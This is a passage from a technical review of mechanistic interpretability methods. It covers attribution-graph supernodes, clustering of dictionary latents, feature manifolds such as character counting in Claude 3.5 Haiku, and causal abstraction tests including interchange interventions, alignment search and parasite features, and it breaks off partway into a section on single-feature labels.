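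The edge from supernode $S$ to supernode $T$ is a weighted average over the members of $T$:

$$E(S \to T) = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

Here $A'_{ts}$ is the edge from $s$ to $t$ as a fraction of all the input to $t$, and $x_t$ is the fraction of that input that comes from outside $T$. Suppose $T$ has two members. One gets 90% of its input from outside the group, including 60% from $S$, and the other gets 30% from outside, including 10% from $S$. The edge from $S$ to $T$ is $(0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1)/1.2$, or about 0.48, whereas a plain average would be 0.35. A latent that gets most of its input from its own group counts for less, because it mostly passes on what the group already contains.

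A cross-layer transcoder can do some of the grouping before anyone groups features by hand, because a single latent can represent a feature that the model repeats over many layers. The average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder at each layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides an interaction that the separate transcoders showed, in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model does work that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism.

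### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known example is in the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised this association, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital.

The graph was built from a transcoder with 30 million latents, and its nodes were grouped into supernodes such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". Alongside this two-step route, there is also a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

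To test this diagram, they went back to the original model and steered each group by setting its latents to a negative multiple of their normal activations:

- With "Dallas" suppressed, the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups weakened, but "say a capital" hardly changed. The model named other state capitals.
- With "capital" suppressed, "say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, but "Texas" hardly changed.
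- With "say a capital" suppressed, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

The researchers then took the "California" group from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is the most persuasive of these tests because it changes the answer to the one expected from the diagram, whereas suppressing a group shows only that the answer depends on it. For some other swaps, they had to activate the new group more strongly, particularly when it represented a place that isn't a US state.

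Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust the membership to fit the results. But these experiments test the diagram much more than the grouping. If five latents in a group of six cause the effect, steering all six together will still appear to work, and the experiment won't show that the sixth doesn't belong. Group size also matters. In the acronym example, the "say D\_" group had six members, while "say \_A" had only one. Reversing "say \_A" had little effect on the answer until the researchers steered it five times as hard.

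The setup also guarantees some of the agreement. With attention frozen, suppressing one latent almost has to change the latents it feeds directly by the amount in the graph. Effects on latents several steps away and on the model's answer are more informative. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect. They describe this kind of validation as very coarse.

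Predictions based on groups of features can be coarse, as an addition problem shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers $36 + 59$ through parallel paths, some for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. With the "ends in 6" group suppressed, it answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The groups were enough to predict that the last digit would change and the tens digit would not, but not to predict the new digit.

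Grouping latents into a supernode discards the differences between them. One of the "Texas" latents, for example, fires on law and government in Texas. The legal part is irrelevant to the Dallas prompt but might be what matters on a prompt about Texas courts, and a box labelled "Texas" would hide it. Different prompts can also activate different members of the same family, so two diagrams with a "Texas" box may have few latents in common. This makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism generalises.

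Ameisen and colleagues left readers to judge whether their groups were coherent. They also chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts such as "this is a maths problem". To test a group quantitatively, a researcher can steer each member separately and compare its effects with those of the whole group. A member that pushes the answer in the opposite direction doesn't belong in the group. A stricter test is to replace the members' separate activations with one shared strength, scaled by a fixed proportion for each member, and measure how much the model's output changes.

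Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is for one model and the methods of early 2025, and the cases they published are the successes. The graphs can fail for several reasons besides grouping, such as when a computation depends on why the model attends to particular tokens.

### Automatic supernodes

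Grouping by hand is slow, but in 2025 Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace it. They tried clustering latents by their decoder directions and by their connections in the graph, but neither produced the full range of groups they needed. This makes sense because the right group for "Digital" depends on whether the prompt asks for an acronym or a fact about computers, and a latent's decoder direction doesn't change with the prompt.

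*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) instead gives a language model descriptions of the latents and asks it to group them. By automated measures, the resulting supernodes were as interpretable as those made by humans. The method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one. This is a strong result, but the task is favourable because the intermediate step is always an obvious concept with a name.

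This approach depends on accurate descriptions. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled addition latents from example texts, they thought one latent represented any sum ending in 5, but it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A language model working from that label would put the latent in the wrong group. An interpretability score might not reveal the mistake, because a group can be easy to describe even if its members do different things.

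*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2026) relies less on descriptions. It runs a small set of extra prompts about the relevant concepts, records how each latent responds, and groups the latents by fixed rules. Two latents with similar labels can be placed in different groups if they respond differently. An earlier LessWrong post on the method, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, covers only short factual prompts on Gemma 2 2B. It expresses low confidence that the method would work on long reasoning or larger models without changes, and its causal tests were planned but not yet run.

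### Families and clusters

A supernode applies to one prompt. To group a whole dictionary, researchers use statistics from many inputs, most simply how often latents fire together. Deng and Jin (2026), in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, built co-firing networks for two small Gemma 3 models, using 16,384 latents for each MLP layer and a million tokens of text. They then analysed the networks with tools neuroscientists use to find communities of brain regions that are active together. In any such network, two or three coincidences can look like a strong link between rare latents, because a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens fires only about ten times in a million.

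"Firing together" can also be measured in several ways. Suppose a "punctuation" latent fires on 1,000 tokens, a "comma" latent fires on 100, and 90 of those tokens are the same. Coverage, the share of the comma latent's tokens on which the punctuation latent also fires, is 90%. But the shared tokens are only about 9% of the tokens on which either latent fires, and dividing the number of shared tokens by the geometric mean of the two counts gives 28%. A threshold of 50% would therefore group the two latents only under coverage. Measuring overlap as a share of the tokens on which either latent fires is better for finding near-duplicate latents.

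None of these measures would group "comma" with "semicolon", because no token is both. Counting overlap within passages instead of tokens could group them, since texts with semicolons nearly always have commas too. Comparing decoder directions could also group them, if both contain a direction for punctuation. Whether an analysis finds a punctuation family therefore depends on the measure. This is a practical consequence of the proof by Suvorikova and colleagues that two latents can share a direction and never fire together.

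The threshold matters as much as the measure. If latents A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.75, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C could be as low as 0.125, which would put them nearly at right angles. A method that links every pair above 0.7 and groups all connected latents will put all three in one cluster, while a method that requires every pair in a cluster to pass the threshold will separate A from C. Connected clusters can grow into long chains, and a small change in the threshold can merge or split them. It helps to repeat the grouping at several thresholds and trust mainly the groups that survive.

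For clusters of directions, the loss from grouping has a simple formula. Suppose $m$ latents have directions of length 1, every pair has similarity $s$, and only one fires at a time. If a single shared direction replaces them all, the share of each latent's squared length that it preserves is

$$\frac{1 + (m-1)s}{m}$$

With two latents at a similarity of 0.7, the shared direction keeps 85%. With ten, it keeps 73%, and the figure falls towards 70% as the group grows. At a similarity of 0.4, the figure for ten latents is 46%. A researcher can measure this in a real dictionary by replacing each cluster with one direction and recording the rise in reconstruction error and in the model's prediction loss. The rise in prediction loss matters more, because later layers may use only a small part of the vector. Random clusters of the same sizes, built from latents with similar firing rates, make a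 useful baseline.

Good reconstruction still doesn't show that the members do the same job. Only steering them separately can show that, as with supernodes.

### Quantities that lie on a curve

Some families of features have an order that clusters and trees can't express. In 2024, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle. If the circle were exact and the days evenly spaced, "two days later" would be the same rotation from any day. A dictionary could have a correct latent for each of the seven days without showing that rotation.

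Clustering would group the days of the week badly. Neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. With a threshold of 0.7, each day forms its own cluster. With a threshold of 0.6, each day is linked to both of its neighbours, which joins the whole week into one cluster. No threshold separates weekdays from weekends, and a method forced to produce two groups would have to cut the circle at two arbitrary places.

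With a quantity that varies continuously, there isn't even a natural number of latents. Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary covers the circle with $n$ evenly spaced latents, of which only one can fire at a time. The average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

The error is 0.182 for four latents, 0.050 for eight and 0.013 for sixteen. Each doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter, so a larger dictionary can always reduce the error somewhat by dividing the circle into smaller pieces, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* warned.

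If two neighbouring latents can fire together, any three or more evenly spaced latents can reconstruct the whole circle exactly, and the only reason to add more is to reduce the penalty on the sum of activations. Halfway between two latents, that sum is $1/\cos(\pi/n)$, which is 1.41 for four latents, 1.08 for eight and 1.02 for sixteen, so adding latents beyond eight reduces it only slightly. The circle may therefore be split into fewer pieces than the dictionary size allows.

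### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), the most detailed study of such a case, found a similarly small number of pieces. It examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to work out how many characters are already on the line, compare this with the usual width, and check whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, which don't come with character counts, yet by the third line of a text it predicted the breaks well at every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

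Ten latents in a dictionary of 10 million had activity that depended smoothly on the number of characters so far. For example, one fired between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. Latents for higher counts covered wider ranges, and two latents were active at once for most counts.

They also averaged the model's activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. (A curve or surface of this kind is called a manifold.) The ten latents sit at points along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents fill in the rest, with slight kinks. The same computation therefore has two descriptions:

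| Step | In latents | In geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Track the characters so far | Ten latents, each for a range of counts | One position on a curve |
| Compare with the line width | "The previous line had 40–60 characters" and "this line has 35–50" together activate "near the edge" | An attention head rotates one curve to line it up with another |
| Decide whether the next word fits | "Near the edge" and "say 'aluminum'" activate "the next word would overflow" | Space left and word length lie at nearly right angles, so a flat boundary separates the two outcomes |

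The middle row shows why the geometry is shorter. An attention head scores pairs of tokens by a dot product. In a simplified two-dimensional version, let the current count sit at angle $\theta_i$ and the line width at angle $\theta_k$. If the head rotates the count by a fixed angle $\alpha$, the score is

$$\cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \alpha)$$

which peaks when the width exceeds the count by a set amount, whatever the width is. If both quantities lay on straight lines, the dot product would just multiply them and have no such peak. In the real model, the best-matching count and width vectors had a similarity of only about 0.25 before the head's transformation and nearly 1 after it, at a small offset. In latents, the same step is a table of interactions between every count range and every width range. With ten of each, that would be 100 entries for a single rotation.

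The description in latents can be true but needlessly complicated, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work this creates a "complexity tax". The geometric description also led them to a correct prediction. After finding an attention head that gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left in the line, they expected to find others with different offsets, and they did.

Two interventions support the curve interpretation. Removing the six-dimensional subspace badly hurt the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing the average vector for one count with the average vector for another changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only those six dimensions.

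Dictionaries of three sizes cut the curve into about the same number of pieces, with very similar ranges, which is evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary always tiles more finely. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line, where the count is near zero, anchors the pattern. The calculation for two active latents suggests another possible reason, which is that extra pieces soon add little benefit. Some feature splitting did occur within a single range of counts. Three latents covered roughly the same range, but one was active at every line width, one mostly in wide text, and one mostly near the edge of the line.

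### Why a tree doesn't fit, and how to tell

Ten latents in a row have 45 possible groups of neighbours, from pairs up to the full set. A tree with ten leaves can include at most nine of these groups, so it would leave out at least 36 that are just as reasonable. Coverage doesn't help to choose between them. If all counts are equally common, the latents for 35–55 and 45–65 each cover half of the other's activations, so neither is the parent. Grouping them under "middle of the line" would add a boundary that the model doesn't have. A tree can still be right for another property of the same latents. For example, the latent that fires at every line width could reasonably be a parent of the two that prefer particular widths.

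Such a family is easy to miss. Gurnee and colleagues started with probes but found nothing, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. A successful linear probe can also mislead. One of theirs predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which might suggest that the model represents the count along a straight line. Reading example texts didn't reveal the pattern either, because dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks. It became clear only when the researchers used artificial text with a controlled line width.

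Automatic labels can also be unreliable for grouping features. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, 2026) repeats the line-wrapping setup on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. It compares latents that track position with their automatically generated descriptions and finds cases where the descriptions fail. A program that groups latents by description could easily miss this position-tracking family.

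When several latents look like near-duplicates, these checks can reveal a curve:

1. Vary the suspected quantity in controlled text and plot each latent's average activation against it. Overlapping humps in a regular order suggest a curve, while nested ranges suggest parents and children.
2. Put the latents in that order and compare their decoder directions. On a curve packed into a few dimensions, neighbours are similar, latents further apart have negative similarity, and those further still can be positive again.
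3. Average the activation vectors for each value and count how many dimensions the averages need. If 150 values need six, separate latents are probably not the simplest description.
4. Replace the average for one value with the average for another and see whether the model behaves as if the quantity had changed. Small steps should have gradual effects.

The last check matters because packing alone can produce the pattern in the second check. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by the rest, and the same ripples appeared.

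Describing activations by their position on a curve leaves out any variation perpendicular to it. The 95% figure applies to the 150 averages, not to individual activations. Averaging over texts removes the differences between wide and narrow lines that some of the latents had captured. A researcher can measure the loss on real inputs by moving each activation to the nearest point on the curve, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and checking how much the predictions get worse.

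Unusual inputs can expose other gaps. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that heads that normally look back to the previous line break also look at "@@", a marker in lists of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the model's line breaks, even though it didn't lengthen the line. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive were mostly related to code. The explanation that these heads only measure the distance from the last line break therefore works well for prose but is incomplete.

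Ordered quantities do not always form a neat curve. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and numeric size in three open models. They found curves with latents spread along them when the model could compute the quantity from the token itself. Tasks that needed information from several positions, or from meaning, gave higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an exception, because it forms a curve even though the model has to add up the lengths of many earlier tokens. The geometric description is also hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues needed the latents to know where to look, and for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as choosing "aluminum" as the next word, they had only the description in latents.

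## Testing whether a coarse description is causally accurate

Swapping "Texas" for "California" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku tested one prediction of one diagram. Causal abstraction generalizes this kind of experiment. To test whether a network works like some simpler model, a researcher changes corresponding parts of both and checks whether the results still agree. The simpler model can be very coarse, but it must correctly predict the effects of these changes.

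### What has to match

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory for neural networks. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A network is a causal model with a variable for every neuron, and a short algorithm is one with only a few variables. An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, while the variables downstream still follow their own rules.

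To compare the two, the researcher sorts the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and may leave some neurons out. Each group needs a translation from its activations to the values of its variable. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, and $\text{Run}$ computes all the variables. The function $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's, and $\omega$ does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

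In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input, copy one group's activations, and paste them into a run on a base input. If $h$ is the group and $v$ is its variable, the outputs must satisfy

$$N(b;\; h \leftarrow h(s)) = A(b;\; v \leftarrow v(s))$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$, where $N$ is the network's answer and $A$ is the algorithm's. The pasted values are ones that the network really produces on some input, which isn't true when someone steers a supernode at several times its normal strength.

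*Causal Abstraction* proves that every such simplification combines three operations: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Pruning an attribution graph ignores variables, and drawing a supernode merges them. Merging values also determines how fine-grained the description is. *Causal Abstraction* uses a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet target. "Red" is the better cause to name because it covers exactly the colors that make the bird peck.

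A coarse description that merges values can match a network's ordinary outputs and still be causally inaccurate. One network in the paper finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0)$, $\max(x_2 - x_1, 0)$ and $x_1 + x_2$, adding all three and halving the total. The coarse model replaces the first two values with one bit, "$x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$", and uses it to choose whether to output $x_1$ or $x_2$. Both always find the larger number, but they can differ when values from a source input are copied into a run on a base input. With (1, 2) as the base and (5, 1) as the source, copying the bit makes the coarse model output 1, while copying the first two values, 4 and 0, makes the network output $(4 + 0 + 3)/2 = 3.5$. The network uses the size of the difference, which the bit leaves out. The paper presents the coarse model as a valid abstraction, but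 the model doesn't predict the result of this swap.

### Same or different

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through an example of a network that passes the test. Its task, which comes from animal psychology, is to classify two pairs of objects as alike or not. The pairs are alike if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The proposed algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match, checks the second pair in the same way, and compares the two answers.

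Let the four objects be $x_1$ to $x_4$, each 0 or 1. The first layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

Write $a = h_1 + h_2$ and $b = h_3 + h_4$, so that $a$ is 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it is different, and likewise for $b$ and the second pair. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\text{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$, and the output is

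$$y = \text{ReLU}\big(|a - b| - 0.99(a + b)\big)$$

The network's answer is "alike" when $y$ is zero. If the items match in both pairs, $y = 0$. If they match in only one pair, $y = 0.01$. If they match in neither, the expression in brackets is −1.98, so $y = 0$ again. The last two output weights have to be −0.99, because with +0.99 two mismatched pairs would give 1.98 and the answer would be wrong.

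The variable "the first pair is the same" corresponds to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, and is true when they are equal. Suppose the base is (0, 0, 1, 0), whose first pair is the same and whose second is different, and the source starts with (1, 0). Pasting in the source's $h_1$ and $h_2$ makes $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so the answer changes to "alike". The algorithm predicts this, since both pairs now count as different. The base and the source each have four possible first pairs, and the prediction is right in all 16 combinations, whatever the second pair is.

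Now suppose a researcher had matched the same variable to $h_1$ alone:

| First pair in the source | Value copied into $h_1$ | What the algorithm expects | Correct, out of four base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | different | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | different | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | same | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | same | 3 |

This gives 11 out of 16, or 69%. Leaving the network alone would already give 8 out of 16, because base and source agree about sameness half the time. All three errors where the algorithm expects "different" come from (0, 1), the case that $h_2$ detects.

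The unit $h_1$ represents "the first object is larger than the second". An algorithm with that variable and a second one for "the second object is larger than the first", matched to $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, also predicts the result of every swap. So does an algorithm with no intermediate variables, since it only has to give the right answers. All three descriptions are accurate, so the test can't be used to choose between them. It does rule out matching the coarse claim about sameness to a unit that is too fine for it.

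### Looking for the variable in a rotated space

This network was designed so that each variable would have its own units, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same-different task, no grouping of neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating the hidden layer revealed a match.

The method that finds such rotations is distributed alignment search. It learns an orthogonal matrix $R$, which changes the axes without stretching anything, and swaps a few of the new coordinates instead of whole neurons:

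$$h' = R^{\top}\big(P R\, h_s + (I - P) R\, h_b\big)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and $P$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $R$ to make the network's answer after a swap match the algorithm's, while the network's weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

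Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, used this on Pythia, a family of open language models. Each text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, so the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a rotation, the accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect only after full training, and it rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. We would expect this if the search is finding something the model has learned.

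### If any mapping is allowed

A rotation can only find variables that the network represents linearly, and there are known exceptions, at least in small recurrent networks. An obvious response is to allow more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that with no limit on the mapping, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

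- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state at any layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem relies heavily on the second assumption, that every state identifies its input. This lets a sufficiently complicated mapping act as a lookup table. The mapping can compute the value that any algorithm's variable would have on a given input, store it in one coordinate, and use the other coordinates to keep track of everything else. After a swap, it returns a state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. How the network solves the task therefore hardly matters. The theorem does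 not show whether anyone could learn such a mapping from a limited number of examples.

Their experiments show that training can find some of these mappings. In a small network trained on the same-different task, rotations matched the algorithm well in early layers and much worse in the third. With a flexible, invertible neural network as the mapping, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the rotation results alone don't show where the network stores the variables. Flexible mappings also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random, untrained weights.

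On the task with Juana and Kristi, an eight-layer mapping was nearly perfect at every stage of the 410-million-parameter model's training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The flexible mapping also aligned the algorithm with untrained models of every size tested. These models violate the fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. A mapping this powerful can learn the task itself, and its success can then be mistaken for evidence that the model implements the algorithm.

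### Predicting new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but don't think it ruins the approach. They think the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets a researcher control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But many true claims of this kind explain very little. People usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't tried, and they can't do that with a mapping that works like a lookup table.

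In one thought experiment, a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces match, meaning that the pictures are the same within both pairs or different within both. If the child really compares the two relations, the same skill should carry over to arrows pointing up and down. If it doesn't, the child has something narrower than a general idea of sameness, even if they did well on the original test.

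A result from Sutter, Minder and colleagues supports this reply. Their mappings did well on held-out sentences with names from the training data, but had low accuracy on sentences with new names. A random split of the data therefore isn't a strong enough test. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that is irrelevant to the algorithm, such as using new names, or a different currency in a question about prices. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict whether a model would answer such variants correctly, including some for which other prediction methods failed.

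They also argue that the mappings are hard to find, and that even flexible neural networks failed to learn them. This is true of only one algorithm in the experiments, which copies the first object before doing anything else and stayed at around 50%. For the other algorithms, the networks learned the mappings without much difficulty. The reply therefore depends on generalisation, with little added by the difficulty of learning.

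Testing only on 0s and 1s would miss errors even in the handmade network. If its inputs can be any numbers, the network gives the wrong answer when both pairs are different but one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. With differences of 1 and 200, for example, $y$ is $199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01$, so the network wrongly answers "not alike". The algorithm therefore describes the network exactly when the inputs are 0s and 1s, but only approximately when they can be any numbers.

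### Linear mappings can mislead too

Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids the general theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this isn't a complete safeguard. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. A swap along the combined direction makes the property appear to cause the output.

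Suppose a model's activations have one coordinate for the subject's gender, at −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and another that controls whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). Both subjects are singular, so their activations are (−3, −1) and (3, −1). Gender has no effect on the verb. If we swap only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1), with "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the activation moves from (−3, −1) to (0, 2) and the verb becomes plural. In an interchange test, this would count as evidence that the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

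Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this nonsensical rule in Pythia-1b, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also prove that rotations alone can find parasites under stricter conditions. The gender rule does little harm because nobody would seriously propose it, but their second case is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark had suggested it might use a carry variable, which is on when the last digits add to ten or more. Rotations couldn't find this variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping did, and swapping it changed the answer by ten as predicted.

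Three further checks suggest that it was a parasite:

- Removing the two dimensions that the mapping had found reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The researchers moved activations to points all over this two-dimensional space. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, the corresponding directions were not at right angles.
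- They could use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry wouldn't do.

None of these is decisive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. But the removal test is easy to run and, unlike swapping, tests whether the model needs the variable to do the task.

### A simple description that is sometimes wrong

Exact agreement is rare outside handmade examples, so *Causal Abstraction* also defines approximate abstraction, which scores how much the two models disagree. The score depends on the researcher's choice of disagreement measure, probability distribution over interventions, and way to summarise the results, such as the average. Interchange intervention accuracy is a score of this kind.

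The paper's example is a coarse model of addition that keeps only the tens. It turns 27 + 64 into 20 + 60 and gets 80, while the true sum, 91, rounds down to 90. The model is ten too low whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5. If every number in the test ended in 4 or less, the error would be zero. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also describes the inputs and interventions used to measure it.

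A more accurate description isn't always worth the added complexity. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the same-different algorithm except that it treats one mismatched pair as the same. A second algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but the simpler one may explain more. It lets us say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents this pair. Under the second algorithm there is no mistake, because the variable means "the same, or this particular pair".

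Adding a carry rule to the coarse model of addition makes it more complicated, as does adding an exception for one odd pair, but the carry rule is much easier to justify. It removes the errors in 45% of cases and applies equally to untested numbers, while the exception removes a single error and predicts nothing new. A reasonable way to compare the two descriptions is to fit both on some inputs and test them on inputs of a different kind. Extra detail that improves the score only on the original inputs is probably memorised. The main reason to keep an exception anyway is that it matters for the description's purpose, as a rare but harmful behaviour would.

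The complexity of the mapping matters as well as that of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues point out that researchers who use probes had the same argument years ago, because a powerful enough probe can also learn a task by itself, and never settled it. There is still no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, but researchers can report the score for several kinds of mapping, starting with the simplest, and run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy scores nearly as high, the result is little evidence of what the network has learned.

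### Which algorithm, at which level

Several algorithms can pass these tests on the same network, which raises the question of when two of them are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. Whether two interpretations are equivalent depends on the level of abstraction, and they find that a definition of equivalence that doesn't fix a level has pathological consequences.

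Sun and Toneva tested this with six handwritten algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and then check it, and two use counting. For each algorithm, they generated 100 transformers that implement it, then measured how well a linear function could map one model's hidden activations to another's. Their score is near 1 if two algorithms can't be told apart by these comparisons and near 0 if they can. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

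The four sorting algorithms are the same at the level of "sort, then check", but they differ at a finer level that includes how they sort. If we compare only inputs and outputs, all six algorithms are the same. A coarser interpretation fits more networks, so we learn less from it about any one of them. In the extreme case, an interpretation with no intermediate steps fits every network that gives the right answers.

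The method could also reduce the number of models that researchers need to interpret. On the task of naming the person who receives something, scores averaged 0.73 among Pythia models of different sizes, 0.92 between two GPT-2 models, and 0.13 across the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that mapped the models' circuits for this task. If the result holds up, an interpretation of a small Pythia model could be used for one many times larger. But the comparison assumes that linear similarity is the right measure, and two pairings across the families scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva couldn't explain.

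Passing an interchange test also supports weaker conclusions than people often draw from it. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence. Observation shows that an activation and a behaviour are correlated. Intervention shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour, on average, over the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim goes further and concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt if the activation had been different. Supporting it requires assumptions about everything that stays fixed.

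Swapping activations can show that a group of neurons or directions is sufficient to control the output, but not that the model needs that group, or that no other group would work equally well. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a paper calls something "the circuit" for a behaviour after an experiment that found one way to change that behaviour. Their count depends on how they interpreted loosely used verbs such as "encodes", so it measures ambiguous wording more than false results. If swaps change the answer as a coarse description's algorithm predicts, that isn't enough to show that the model uses that algorithm. This claim also needs evidence from removing the variable, testing new kinds of input, and showing that rival algorithms fail the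 same tests.

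## What can be claimed about a single feature

Most interpretability claims are much narrower than "the model runs this algorithm". Someone looks up one latent, finds a label such as "words that start with S", and concludes that the model represents that property there. This conclusion combines a claim about content, which is what the model represents, with a claim about the vehicle, which is whatever inside the model carries that content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws this distinction from the philosophy of representation. A researcher can be right about the content but wrong about the vehicle. For example, Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of "short", but the latent labelled for words that start with S doesn't carry that information.

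### Rewriting two labels

That S latent is number 6510 in an SAE for layer 3. Its label gets more accurate, and longer, in four stages:

1. "Words that start with S." A person would probably write this after reading the texts that activate the latent most strongly.
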